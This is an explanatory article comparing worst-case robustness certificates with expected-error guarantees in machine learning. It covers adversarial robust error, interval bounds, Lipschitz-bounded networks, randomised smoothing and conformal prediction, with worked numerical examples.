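# Worst-case robustness guarantees and expected-error guarantees in machine learning

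## What each kind of guarantee promises

In machine learning, a performance guarantee is a proven statement that a model's mistakes stay within a stated bound. The two main kinds are worst-case and expected-error guarantees. A worst-case guarantee covers every case in a stated set, however improbable. An example is a guarantee that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 3% cannot alter a classifier's answer on a given photograph. An expected-error guarantee covers the average over cases that arrive at random. An example is a guarantee that the classifier will get at most 5% of future photographs wrong, which does not cover any particular photograph. The two kinds can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders, and each requires an assumption that the other does not.

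### Loss, average and maximum

Both kinds start from a loss, a number that says how bad an output is on one case. For a classifier the usual choice is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Write f for the model, x for an input, y for its correct answer and L(f(x), y) for the loss. A distribution D describes how often each pair of input and answer turns up. The expected error is then the average loss over D:

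expected error = E[ L(f(x), y) ]

The worst-case error is the largest loss over all cases in a stated set, regardless of how often each case occurs. In *Beyond generalization*, the philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023) contrast uncertainty analysis, which weights scenarios by how likely they are, with robustness, which treats every scenario in its domain equally. A single outlier can therefore violate a worst-case guarantee while barely changing the average loss.

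The stated set is usually a perturbation set, which *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) defines as a map U from each input x to the altered versions U(x) that an adversary may choose. For images, U(x) is often the set of all images in which each pixel differs from the original by at most a radius ε. A certificate for x is a proof that the model's answer stays the same across all of U(x).

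With a loss of 0 or 1, the maximum over a whole population of inputs says very little. It equals 1 as soon as the model fails on a single input, and nearly every real model fails on some. Researchers therefore tend to report a hybrid, with the maximum on the inside and an average on the outside. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the target of training, and traced the idea back to the statistician Abraham Wald. For the 0-or-1 loss the hybrid is the robust error, the share of inputs for which some member of the perturbation set fools the model:

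robust error = E[ max over x′ in U(x) of L(f(x′), y) ]

The robust error is never lower than the expected error, because U(x) includes the unaltered input. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) note in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that the two are equal when the radius is zero.

The two guarantees fit one template:

| | Worst-case guarantee | Expected-error guarantee |
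|---|---|---|
| What it bounds | The loss, or the change in output, on a given input | The average loss |
| Over which cases | Every member of U(x) | Cases drawn from D |
| How the cases count | All of them, equally | By how often they occur |
| Form | max over x′ in U(x) of L(f(x′), y) ≤ τ | E[ L(f(x), y) ] ≤ α |
| Assumption | Whatever happens to the input in use lies in U(x) and leaves the correct answer unchanged | The cases behind the bound and the future cases are exchangeable |

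Exchangeability means that reordering the cases would leave their joint probability unchanged. It is weaker than the familiar assumption that cases are independent draws from one distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an example with two values, each 0 or 1. The pairs (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 1/8 each, and (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 3/8 each. Swapping the two values leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the values are exchangeable. They are not independent, because the chance that the second value is 1 is 3/4 if the first is 0 but 1/4 if the first is 1.

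### Four places where an average can enter

Most real guarantees mix the two kinds. The choice between "for all" and "on average" comes up at four separate points, and the same guarantee can use "for all" at some and "on average" at others.

An expected-error guarantee averages over test inputs, so it can hold even when the error is high on one group of them. Suppose that 90% of a classifier's photographs show daylight scenes, with an error of 1%, and 10% show night scenes, with an error of 31%. The expected error is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 31% = 4%. A guarantee of "at most 5%" is true of this model, but a user who photographs only night scenes should expect an error of 31%. A guarantee that covered each group separately would need a bound of at least 31% for night scenes.

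The classic worst-case guarantee requires a model's answer to stay right under every allowed perturbation of an input. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) relaxes this to most perturbations. For a chosen tolerance ρ, an input counts as safe if a randomly drawn perturbation leaves the answer right with probability at least 1 − ρ. With ρ at 1%, an input is safe even if one perturbation in 200 makes the answer wrong. The relaxation is meant to reduce the accuracy that adversarially trained models lose, a disproportionate share of which the paper attributes to a few rare perturbations.

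Guarantees also differ in how they treat the calibration data, the labelled cases held back to set a threshold or a bound. Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into sets of answers that contain the true one with a chosen probability. Its guarantee is normally marginal, which *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) defines as averaged over both the data used to build the sets and the test case. A marginal error of 10% could mean a 10% error after every possible draw of calibration data, or no errors after nine draws in ten and only errors after the tenth. Someone with a single calibration set would prefer a calibration-conditional guarantee, which holds for that calibration set with a stated confidence, say 95%.

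An expected-error guarantee can refer to one distribution or to every member of an ambiguity set, a collection of distributions any of which might be the true one. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe conformal prediction as distribution-free, and its guarantee does hold for any distribution, provided the calibration cases and the test case come from the same one. A guarantee over an ambiguity set is meant for the harder problem in which the test distribution may differ from the one that produced the data.

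Robust error is calculated by taking the maximum error over perturbations of each test input, then averaging over test inputs from one distribution. The word "robust" refers only to the maximum over perturbations.

### Two models, two rankings

A hypothetical example shows how far the measures can diverge. The whole distribution consists of 1,000 equally likely photographs, so there is no sampling error, and each photograph has a fixed perturbation set.

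| Photographs out of 1,000 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without any alteration | 20 | 100 |
| Right, but some allowed alteration makes the answer wrong | 580 | 150 |
| Right under every allowed alteration | 400 | 750 |
| Expected error | 2% | 10% |
| Robust error | 60% | 25% |

The robust error is the sum of the first two rows. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in general, robust error equals ordinary error plus a "boundary error". The boundary error is the share of inputs that the model gets right but that lie so close to its decision boundary that an allowed alteration can move them across it.

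A has the lower expected error and B has the lower robust error, so the better choice depends on whether anyone is likely to tamper with the inputs. A makes a fifth as many errors as B when sorting holiday pictures that nobody has a reason to tamper with. When screening images from people who want to get past the screen, A fails on 60% of the inputs and B on 25%.

Between these extremes, the better choice depends on how common tampering is. Suppose an adversary alters a share q of the photographs, picked without regard to the model, and finds a damaging alteration wherever one exists. A's overall error is then 2% + 58% × q, and B's is 10% + 15% × q. The two are equal when q is 8/43, or about 19%. A is the better choice below that share, and B is better above it. The calculation requires a value for q, which people who ask for a worst-case guarantee usually don't have. An adversary who could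 also choose which photograph to alter would make either model err every time, since each gets at least 20 photographs wrong without any alteration.

Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme example. Inputs are points spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε, and the adversary may move any point by up to ε. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has an expected error of 0% but a robust error of 100%, because the adversary can move every point into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that labels every point positive has an expected error and a robust error of 50%.

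Robust error compares the model's prediction on the altered input with the label of the original. In this case, the classifier that has learned the stripes labels the altered point correctly, but the definition still counts an error. This convention does no harm when the changes to a photograph are invisible. But if the perturbation set is wide enough to turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, the definition penalises a model for correctly reading the 8.

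### What each guarantee assumes

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2019), in *guarantee is another word for assumption*, calls a guarantee "a theorem, a logical implication from assumptions", and says that anyone who claims one for a statistical method is making an assumption. A reader objected that, without any assumption about the data, a clustering algorithm can provably finish within a set number of steps and return a solution whose objective value is at most 1.5 times the optimum. Gelman accepted this for such algorithms, since his point concerned guarantees about the accuracy of estimates and predictions.

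A robustness certificate guarantees that no input in U(x), the set of allowed perturbations of x, changes the network's answer. This is a mathematical fact about a fixed function, so its truth doesn't depend on any assumption about the data. Anyone who relies on the certificate in practice, however, assumes that whatever happens to the input will stay within U(x). An expected-error guarantee needs an assumption in the theorem itself, because the proof requires exchangeability or a substitute for it.

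Both assumptions fail in ordinary ways. Szyller (2026), in *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?*, a lecture on guarantees in trustworthy machine learning, points out that the usual perturbation sets, balls of bounded size around an input, do not cover rotations or colour shifts. If someone rotates the photograph by ten degrees, the model may still answer correctly, but the certificate no longer guarantees it. A wider set would cover more changes, but someone still has to decide which changes matter. Freiesleben and Grote argue that a universal domain makes little sense, since for any model some deployment distribution exists on which its performance drops.

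Expected-error guarantees usually fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the distribution that supplied the data and the one met in use. Freiesleben and Grote cite a system for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that had matched certified ophthalmologists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because staff had taken them in poor light. A 5% error bound proved on well-lit images would not have applied to that clinic. Covariate shift is a milder form in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and correct answer stays the same.

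Two further terms describe why a model errs or why its users are unsure. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the task itself. According to *JUCAL* (2026), even a person who knew the true probability of every answer would face it. If one in ten skin lesions that look identical in a photograph is malignant, the most accurate single answer for that group is wrong 10% of the time. More photographs of the same kind will not help, though a further measurement, such as a biopsy, might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true distribution, and it shrinks as data accumulate. *Machine Learning* (2025) finds that most of the literature roughly follows this usage, and that in machine learning, epistemic uncertainty usually concerns the trained model's parameters.

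Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the analysis. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which looks aleatoric until someone knows the coin's full physical state. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the standard view contains contradictions. A rough distinction is enough for bounding errors. Aleatoric uncertainty sets a lower limit on the expected error, and epistemic uncertainty is the reason anyone needs a proof about D.

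### Guarantees and scores

A score on a test set is a measurement, and turning it into a guarantee requires a confidence level and an assumption about how the test cases were drawn. Suppose a model makes 20 errors on 1,000 test cases that played no part in building it, for a score of 2%. If the cases are independent draws from D, the standard binomial calculation guarantees with 95% confidence that the expected error is below about 2.9%. A larger test set would narrow the 0.9-point margin between the score and the bound.

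Scores against known attacks do not convert in this way. An attack searches U(x) for an alteration that makes the model err. If it finds one, the input definitely counts towards the robust error. If it finds none, either no such alteration exists or the search was too weak, so the attack's success rate is only a lower limit on the share of test inputs that a stronger attack could break. Szyller separates empirical evidence ("we tested it") from statistical guarantees, which hold with some probability, and formal guarantees, which provably hold. A failed attack is empirical evidence, and treating it as a bound means assuming that no attacker will ever do better than the tester.

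Mądry and colleagues show how strong such evidence can look. Their network for handwritten digits kept an accuracy of more than 89% against the strongest attacks in their tests, and their network for small colour photographs kept 46%. To check whether their search was missing more damaging alterations, they started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The resulting losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, but they acknowledged that isolated alterations with a much higher loss might exist. The 89% was a good result for 2017, but it does not limit how far another attack could lower the accuracy.

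The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose an attack finds the damaging alteration for all 150 of B's breakable photographs but for only a third of A's 580. B's measured robust error is 25%, which is correct. A's is about 21%, which is too low because the attack missed the other two-thirds, and A now seems safer on both measures. Running the same attack on ten times as many photographs would make the 21% figure more precise but wouldn't correct it.

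## Bounding the worst case over small changes to an input

Ruling out a damaging alteration, which no failed attack can do, takes a certificate. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, define a certificate as a rule that outputs 1 or 0 for each input x and satisfies

cert(x) = 1 ⇒ f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in U(x)

A rule with this property is sound, meaning that it never certifies an input if some allowed alteration would change the answer. A sound rule may still output 0 for a stable input, so a 0 means only that the rule did not prove the input stable. A rule is complete if it certifies every stable input. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a rule that always outputs 0 is sound and a rule that always outputs 1 is complete. It is harder to stay sound while certifying enough inputs to be useful.

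Many methods return a radius instead of a yes or no, and a radius requires a measure of distance. The ℓ2 distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to their pixel values. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 radius of 1 is enough to change one pixel by all 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

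### Passing intervals through a network

The simplest sound method tracks the range of values that each part of a network can take. Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, both equal to 0.5, and an adversary may move each by up to 0.1. Both inputs then lie between 0.4 and 0.6. One layer computes

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

and the network answers "A" whenever the margin h1 − h2 − 0.5 is positive. On the unaltered input the margin is 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the answer is A.

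For any allowed alteration, x1 + x2 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x1 − x2 lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Setting negative values to zero leaves h1 between 0.8 and 1.2 and h2 between 0 and 0.2. The margin is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.1. Because the margin is always positive, no allowed alteration changes the answer.

Changing the 0.5 in the margin to 0.7 lowers the calculated bound to −0.1, so the method can't certify that the network is stable. The network is still stable, because the true minimum of the margin is 0.1. The bound is too low because interval propagation treats h1 and h2 as if they could vary independently. It combines the lowest h1, 0.8, with the highest h2, 0.2, but these can't occur together. The first requires both inputs to be 0.4, while the second requires x1 to be 0.6 and x2 to be 0.4. In a deep network, the gap between the bound and the true minimum tends to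 grow from layer to layer.

An exact verifier avoids the slack by splitting the problem into cases. If x1 is at least x2, the margin equals 2 × x2 − 0.7, which is at least 0.1. If x1 is smaller, the margin equals x1 + x2 − 0.7, which is also at least 0.1. A network with 30 units whose sign is uncertain can produce over a billion cases. Good solvers discard most of them, but they can't always do so. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a 2026 tutorial on certified networks by Brau, Piras and colleagues, cites a 2017 proof that complete verification is NP-complete for networks of this common type, so no known algorithm avoids very rapid growth in running time on the hardest instances. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. Most current research is on incomplete verifiers, which Brau and colleagues still consider too slow for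 systems that must respond in near real time.

### Building the bound into the network

Designers can also limit in advance how sharply a network reacts to its input. A network's Lipschitz constant L is the most that its output scores can move per unit of movement in the input. If L is known, a certificate takes one run of the network. For ℓ2 distance, the certified radius is

(top score − second score) / (√2 × L)

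With a Lipschitz constant of L = 1 and top two scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the certified radius is 0.4/√2, or about 0.28. The factor of √2 is needed because one score can fall while the other rises.

Every network made of standard layers other than attention has such a constant, but its value is usually unknown. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound that is often far too high. For ten layers with a constant of 2 each, the bound is 1,024, which would shrink the radius in the example to about 0.0003. Researchers therefore constrain each layer to a constant of 1 and train the network to keep its scores well apart.

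Without a known Lipschitz constant, a wide gap between a network's top two scores is weak evidence of stability. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one small photograph. The ordinary network's top score led by 10.2, but that lead vanished at a distance of about 0.07 from the original photograph. The Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same photograph.

### Randomised smoothing

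Randomised smoothing turns any network f into a new classifier g. Earlier researchers had proposed the method with looser bounds, and Cohen and colleagues proved the tight one. To classify an image x, g adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in many copies of x, runs f on each copy, and returns the class that f outputs most often. Let p be the probability that f outputs this class on a random noisy copy.

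If an adversary moves x by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ too. When δ is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and f must give mostly the same votes on both. The proof finds the largest possible loss of votes. Among all classifiers that return the winning class with probability p around x, the one that loses most has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Everything then reduces to one dimension. The boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The adversary's move brings the centre ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations closer to the boundary, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. The winning class therefore keeps a probability of at least

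Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This exceeds one half, and the class stays in the majority, as long as ‖δ‖ is below the certified radius

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.90, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64. A change of length 0.5 equals one standard deviation, so the class keeps at least Φ(1.28 − 1) = Φ(0.28), or about 61%, of the votes. At length 0.64 the bound falls to 50%, and the proof no longer guarantees the prediction. Raising p to 0.99 increases Φ⁻¹(p) to about 2.33 and the radius to about 1.16.

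For a given p, a larger σ gives a larger radius, but the added noise also makes photographs harder to classify, which lowers p. If raising σ from 0.5 to 1 lowers p from 0.90 to 0.70, the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.52. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, argue that no single noise level works well at both small and large radii. Their method chooses a noise level for each image and uses a second smoothed classifier to certify that the choice stays constant for nearby inputs. On small photographs, they report relative gains in certified accuracy over earlier work of 15.6% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75, using about 60% more computation at inference than standard smoothing.

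Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class and 100,000 new ones to estimate its probability. They then replace p in the formula with a lower confidence bound. If the network assigns 90% of the 100,000 copies to the winning class, the 99.9% lower bound on p is about 0.897, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.63. With the same percentage of 1,000 copies, the bound drops to about 0.87 and the radius to 0.56. Sampling also caps the radius, because the bound on p stays just below 1 even if the network assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class. The largest radius it can certify at this σ and confidence is about 1.9.

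This worst-case certificate covers every alteration shorter than R, but at 99.9% confidence, each attempt has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a false certificate. Someone who certifies 10,000 photographs could therefore expect up to ten false certificates. Unlike the probability in an expected-error guarantee, this one comes from noise that the user generates, so it requires no assumption about where the photographs came from.

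The certificate applies to the exact majority vote, but a working system must estimate that vote from a sample and abstain when the sample is close. An adversary who stays inside the radius is very unlikely to obtain a wrong class, but Cohen and colleagues point out that he may be able to force an abstention by bringing the vote near 50%. If a screening system passes abstentions to a human reviewer, forcing them could itself be an attack.

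### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate proves that an answer is stable, but the answer can still be wrong. As Brau and colleagues point out, a model that is confidently wrong about an input will get a certificate that it stays confidently wrong on nearby inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues applied randomised smoothing to ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, at a radius of 0.14. They certified 70.06% of the inputs, but only 56.08% were both certified and correct, so about one certified answer in five was wrong.

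The second figure, certified accuracy, is the one to compare with robust error. Model B in the earlier example got 750 of 1,000 photographs right under every allowed alteration and 100 wrong without any. If 60 of those 100 wrong answers are also stable, a complete certifier would certify 810 photographs. Because only 750 of those are correct, B's certified accuracy would be 75% and its robust error 25%. An incomplete certifier would miss some of the 750, so certified accuracy is a lower limit on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under a known attack is an upper limit. True robust accuracy is sure to lie between the two only if they refer to the same model, norm and radius.

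A certificate with a radius of 0.64 proves nothing about a change of length 0.65. A larger radius also does not easily cover the rotations that the usual perturbation sets miss. Weber (2023), in *Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems*, finds the usual certificates ineffective for such rotations because the rotations have such a large ℓ2 length. Weber instead smooths over the transformation itself, for instance by drawing random angles instead of random pixel noise, and bounds the error from interpolating between pixels. The resulting certificate can cover a range of angles.

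The software may also be wrong. The theorems assume exact real numbers, but certifiers use rounded ones. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and colleagues formally checked the reference code for one well-known certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified a model on 98.42% of a standard set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. Another weakness is that a common method of estimating L approaches the true value from below. Stopping it early makes L too small, and dividing by L then makes the radius too large.

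### Certified and empirical accuracy in 2026

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built Lipschitz-bounded networks with up to two billion parameters and reported the most complete recent figures for certificates without a sampling error. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 consist of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. All radii are ℓ2 distances.

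| Benchmark | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 (0.14) | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were trained with extra images from a generative model. The best earlier network in the same comparison, from 2025, reached 78.3% on CIFAR-10 at the smallest radius, so the gain there is about three points.

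These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and an alteration of length 36/255 spread evenly over all of them changes each by about two-thirds of one brightness step. Certifying larger changes tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images. The two ImageNet rows come from networks that Hu and colleagues trained for different radii, and the one for the larger radius is 16 points less accurate on unaltered photographs. A loss of this size is one reason to seek guarantees that cover most alterations instead of all.

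Smoothing still does better on ImageNet. Zargarbashi and colleagues measured 56.08%, about 15 points above the 41.2% in the table at practically the same radius. Even in 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of a sample of 500 images at radius 1, compared with 22.4% for the new deterministic network. But smoothing takes more computation and has a small chance of giving a false certificate. Zargarbashi and colleagues ran the network 2,000 times per image, while a Lipschitz-bounded network needs one run. They also propose a check that takes much less computation, but its guarantee holds only on average over inputs.

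Certificates for other distances are harder to rank. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), converting ℓ2 certificates can give state-of-the-art results for ℓ∞, but the conversion requires a large ℓ2 radius. Changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a total change with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about four times the largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table. For ℓ1 distance, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 84.3% at radius 0.5 and 76.1% at radius 3. The strongest earlier method in its comparison fell from 69.8% to 29.2% over the same range. The new method uses a linear approximation of the network around each input, so its figures are certified accuracies in the sense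 used here only if the proof also bounds the error of that approximation. Such a large improvement should also be checked independently before it is treated as the record.

Brau and colleagues report that the best accuracy measured under attack on CIFAR-10 is 74%. Bartoldson and colleagues achieved this in 2024, and Brau and colleagues still describe it as the state of the art in October 2026. They don't state the norm or radius, but tests on this benchmark usually let an attack change every colour value by up to 8/255, far more than the certificates in the table cover, so the 74% shouldn't be read as a worse result than the certified 81.7%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the network on 300 million generated images. They extrapolate that such methods would reach a ceiling near 90%, perhaps partly because some altered images become ambiguous, and that getting there would take about 10³⁰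 arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ to train the 74% network.

### Larger models and text

Hu and colleagues reached two billion parameters, which is large for a certified network, and found that accuracy was still rising with size. They reached that size by leaving out attention, the central mechanism of transformers and therefore of today's language models. Attention multiplies the input by itself, so its sensitivity grows with the size of the input. Similarly, the function x² has slope 2x, so no single L bounds its slope for every x. Researchers have designed substitutes for attention with a bounded slope, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older type of image model.

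Text also needs another measure of distance, because a word can't be changed by a fraction such as 0.14. Brau and colleagues describe 2025 work by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that measures distance by counting edits, such as inserting, deleting or replacing a symbol, and certifies a text classifier for a number of edits in a single run. A certificate saves little computation for one edit, because a message of 100 letters has only 2,500 variants with one letter replaced, and a computer can try them all. With two replacements there are about 3 million variants, and with three about 2.5 billion, so a proof that covers them together soon becomes the only practical option.

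Smoothing avoids the problem with attention because it needs only the model's answers, so it works even on a model available only through an online service. With a large language model, though, each of the 2,000 runs takes a lot of computation. The majority vote also requires a fixed list of possible answers, such as a message filter's labels "harmful" and "harmless". Certifying a chatbot that writes free text first requires defining when two differently worded replies count as the same answer.

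## Bounding the expected error on future data

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, but not how often such answers are right. Bounding the error rate requires labelled cases. The earlier binomial calculation used them to bound the error of a fixed model, but a user who needs a 10% error and gets a bound of 15% has to find a better model. Conformal prediction fixes the error rate and lets the size of the answer vary. A classifier that correctly names the animal in a photograph less than 90% of the time may still be able to list two or three animals that include the right one 90% of the time.

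### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and a calibration set of n labelled cases that were not used in training. For an error target α, it works as follows.

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when answer y fits input x badly. For a classifier, this can be 1 minus the probability that the model gives to y.
2. Compute the score of the correct answer on each calibration case.
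3. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new input x, return the set of all answers y whose score s(x, y) is at most q.

With 99 calibration photographs and a 10% error target, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the set for a new photograph contains every label the model gives a probability of at least 0.20. For example, if the model gives 0.55 to "fox", 0.30 to "dog" and 0.10 to "cat", the set is {fox, dog}.

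The proof that such sets contain the correct label 90% of the time only involves counting ranks. Let S be the score of the correct label on the new photograph, and suppose for now that no two scores are equal. The set contains the correct label exactly when S is at most q, the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. If the new case and the 99 calibration cases are exchangeable, so are their 100 scores, because the same fixed formula produced each one. S is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at most q exactly when no more than 89 calibration scores are below it, which means its rank is 90 or lower. The probability of that is 90/100.

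This argument doesn't depend on the accuracy of the model or the shape of the distribution, and it still holds when scores tie. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) breaks ties at random and shows that they can only raise the coverage, by at most the size of the largest tied block divided by n + 1. In the extreme case, a model gives every label the same probability, so all its scores tie and every label passes the threshold. The set then always covers the right answer but gives the user no information.

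The "+ 1" in the formula matters most for small calibration sets. With 100 calibration photographs, the formula sets the threshold at the 91st score, which gives 90.1% coverage. A threshold at the 90th score would cover 90 of the 100 photographs, but a new score would fall below it with probability 90/101, or 89.1%. With eight calibration cases, k is 9 and there is no ninth score, so the threshold is set to infinity and the set contains every label. A 10% target therefore needs at least nine calibration cases.

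The guarantee requires exchangeability, which is violated if the threshold is based on scores from the training photographs. Those scores are usually too low, because the model has fitted those photographs, so the threshold would cover too few new cases. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues also warn against comparing two models on the calibration set and keeping the better one. The choice then depends on the calibration cases but not on the new case, so the guarantee no longer follows. It also no longer holds when the new cases come from a different distribution or an attacker alters them.

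Full conformal prediction avoids splitting the data. It adds the new input to the training set with each possible answer in turn, retrains the model each time, and keeps the answers whose scores aren't unusual. This makes better use of scarce data, but for a classifier with 1,000 labels it requires 1,000 training runs per photograph.

Any score gives valid coverage, but a poor one gives large sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider the choice of score the most important decision in practice. When the answer is a number, a common score is the distance between the prediction and the truth, which produces an interval of the same width around every prediction. If outcomes are much harder to predict for some patients than for others, the interval will be too wide for the easy patients and too narrow for the hard ones, even though the overall coverage is right. Dividing the distance by an estimate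 of how hard each patient's outcome is to predict can reduce this mismatch.

### Losses other than a missed answer

A set either contains the right answer or misses it, but many tasks allow partial failure. A program that outlines tumours in scans might find 80% of a tumour's pixels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any loss that has an upper limit B and never rises as a caution parameter λ rises. In the tumour example, a higher λ lowers the probability at which the program marks a pixel, so it marks more pixels and misses fewer. If Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration case i, the rule is to choose the smallest λ for which

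(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α.

For a missed answer, the loss is 0 or 1, B is 1, and λ is the score threshold. With 99 calibration cases and a 10% target, the rule becomes (errors + 1)/100 ≤ 0.10, which allows at most nine errors. The smallest threshold with no more than nine scores above it is the 90th smallest score, as before. The rule also works for fractional losses, such as the share of a tumour that is missed. If the missed shares of 99 tumours add up to 8.7 at one setting and 9.2 at the next less cautious one, the left-hand side is 9.7% at the first setting, which passes, and 10.2% at the second, which fails.

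The proof compares the rule with a hypothetical one that also uses the true loss on the new case, and chooses the smallest λ at which the average of all 100 losses is at most α. Under exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its expected loss at this λ is at most α. The real rule assigns the new case the maximum loss B, because its true loss is unknown. The real rule's λ is therefore at least as high as the hypothetical one, and a higher λ never increases the loss. The proof also requires a fully cautious setting at which no case has a loss above α, such as marking the whole scan as tumour, which misses nothing.

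Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on photographs of gut polyps, with 1,000 calibration images, 781 test images and a target of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the program missed 9.87% of a polyp's pixels on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The average is well within one standard deviation of the target, so a large share of the splits presumably went above 10%. Part of the variation comes from the limited number of test images.

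An average loss of 10% could mean that the program misses a tenth of every polyp, or that it outlines nine polyps perfectly and misses the tenth entirely. A doctor who mainly fears the second outcome can choose a different loss, such as one that equals 1 when the program misses more than half of a polyp and 0 otherwise. The same rule then bounds the share of polyps that the program largely misses.

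The requirement that caution never increases the loss excludes some natural goals. Suppose a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and the user wants at most 10% of its answers to be wrong. If one of ten answers is wrong, the error rate is 10%. A higher threshold might remove five of the right answers and leave the wrong one, which raises the rate to 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses that violate the requirement, their rule's expected loss can be arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target.

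Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, replaces this requirement with stability, which measures how much the average loss changes when one case is removed from the data used to choose the setting. The less stable the choice, the further the expected loss may exceed the target. For losses between 0 and 1, with 101 candidate settings and 1,000 calibration cases, his general bound allows an excess of about 7.5 percentage points, so a 10% target guarantees only that the expected loss is at most about 17.5%. With 100,000 cases, the excess falls to about 0.8 points. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also finds an excess that shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of calibration cases. For a model that can abstain from answering, Angelopoulos derives a separate bound that should be much tighter as long as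 the model's confidence ranks its answers reasonably well.

### Coverage for the calibration data actually drawn

The rank argument gives a marginal guarantee. Someone who calibrates once and then processes a million photographs uses a single threshold, whose coverage may be above or below 90%.

If the cases are independent draws from one distribution and no scores tie, the distribution of this coverage is known exactly. A threshold's coverage is the share of the population that scores no higher than the threshold. When this share is computed for each of 99 calibration scores, the results are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The coverage at the 90th smallest score is therefore the 90th smallest of 99 such numbers, which follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Its mean is 0.90 and its variance is 0.9 × 0.1/101, so its standard deviation is about 0.03. About 46% of calibration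 sets give coverage below 90%, and about one in twenty gives coverage below 85%. With 999 calibration cases, the standard deviation falls to about 0.01.

A calibration-conditional guarantee addresses this by raising the threshold. Suppose the user wants 95% confidence that coverage is at least 90%. Under the binomial distribution, coverage falls below 90% with probability 6.1% if the threshold is the 94th smallest of the 99 scores, and with probability 2.5% if it is the 95th. The user therefore needs the 95th, which allows 4 calibration errors instead of 9. This raises average coverage to 95% and makes the prediction sets larger.

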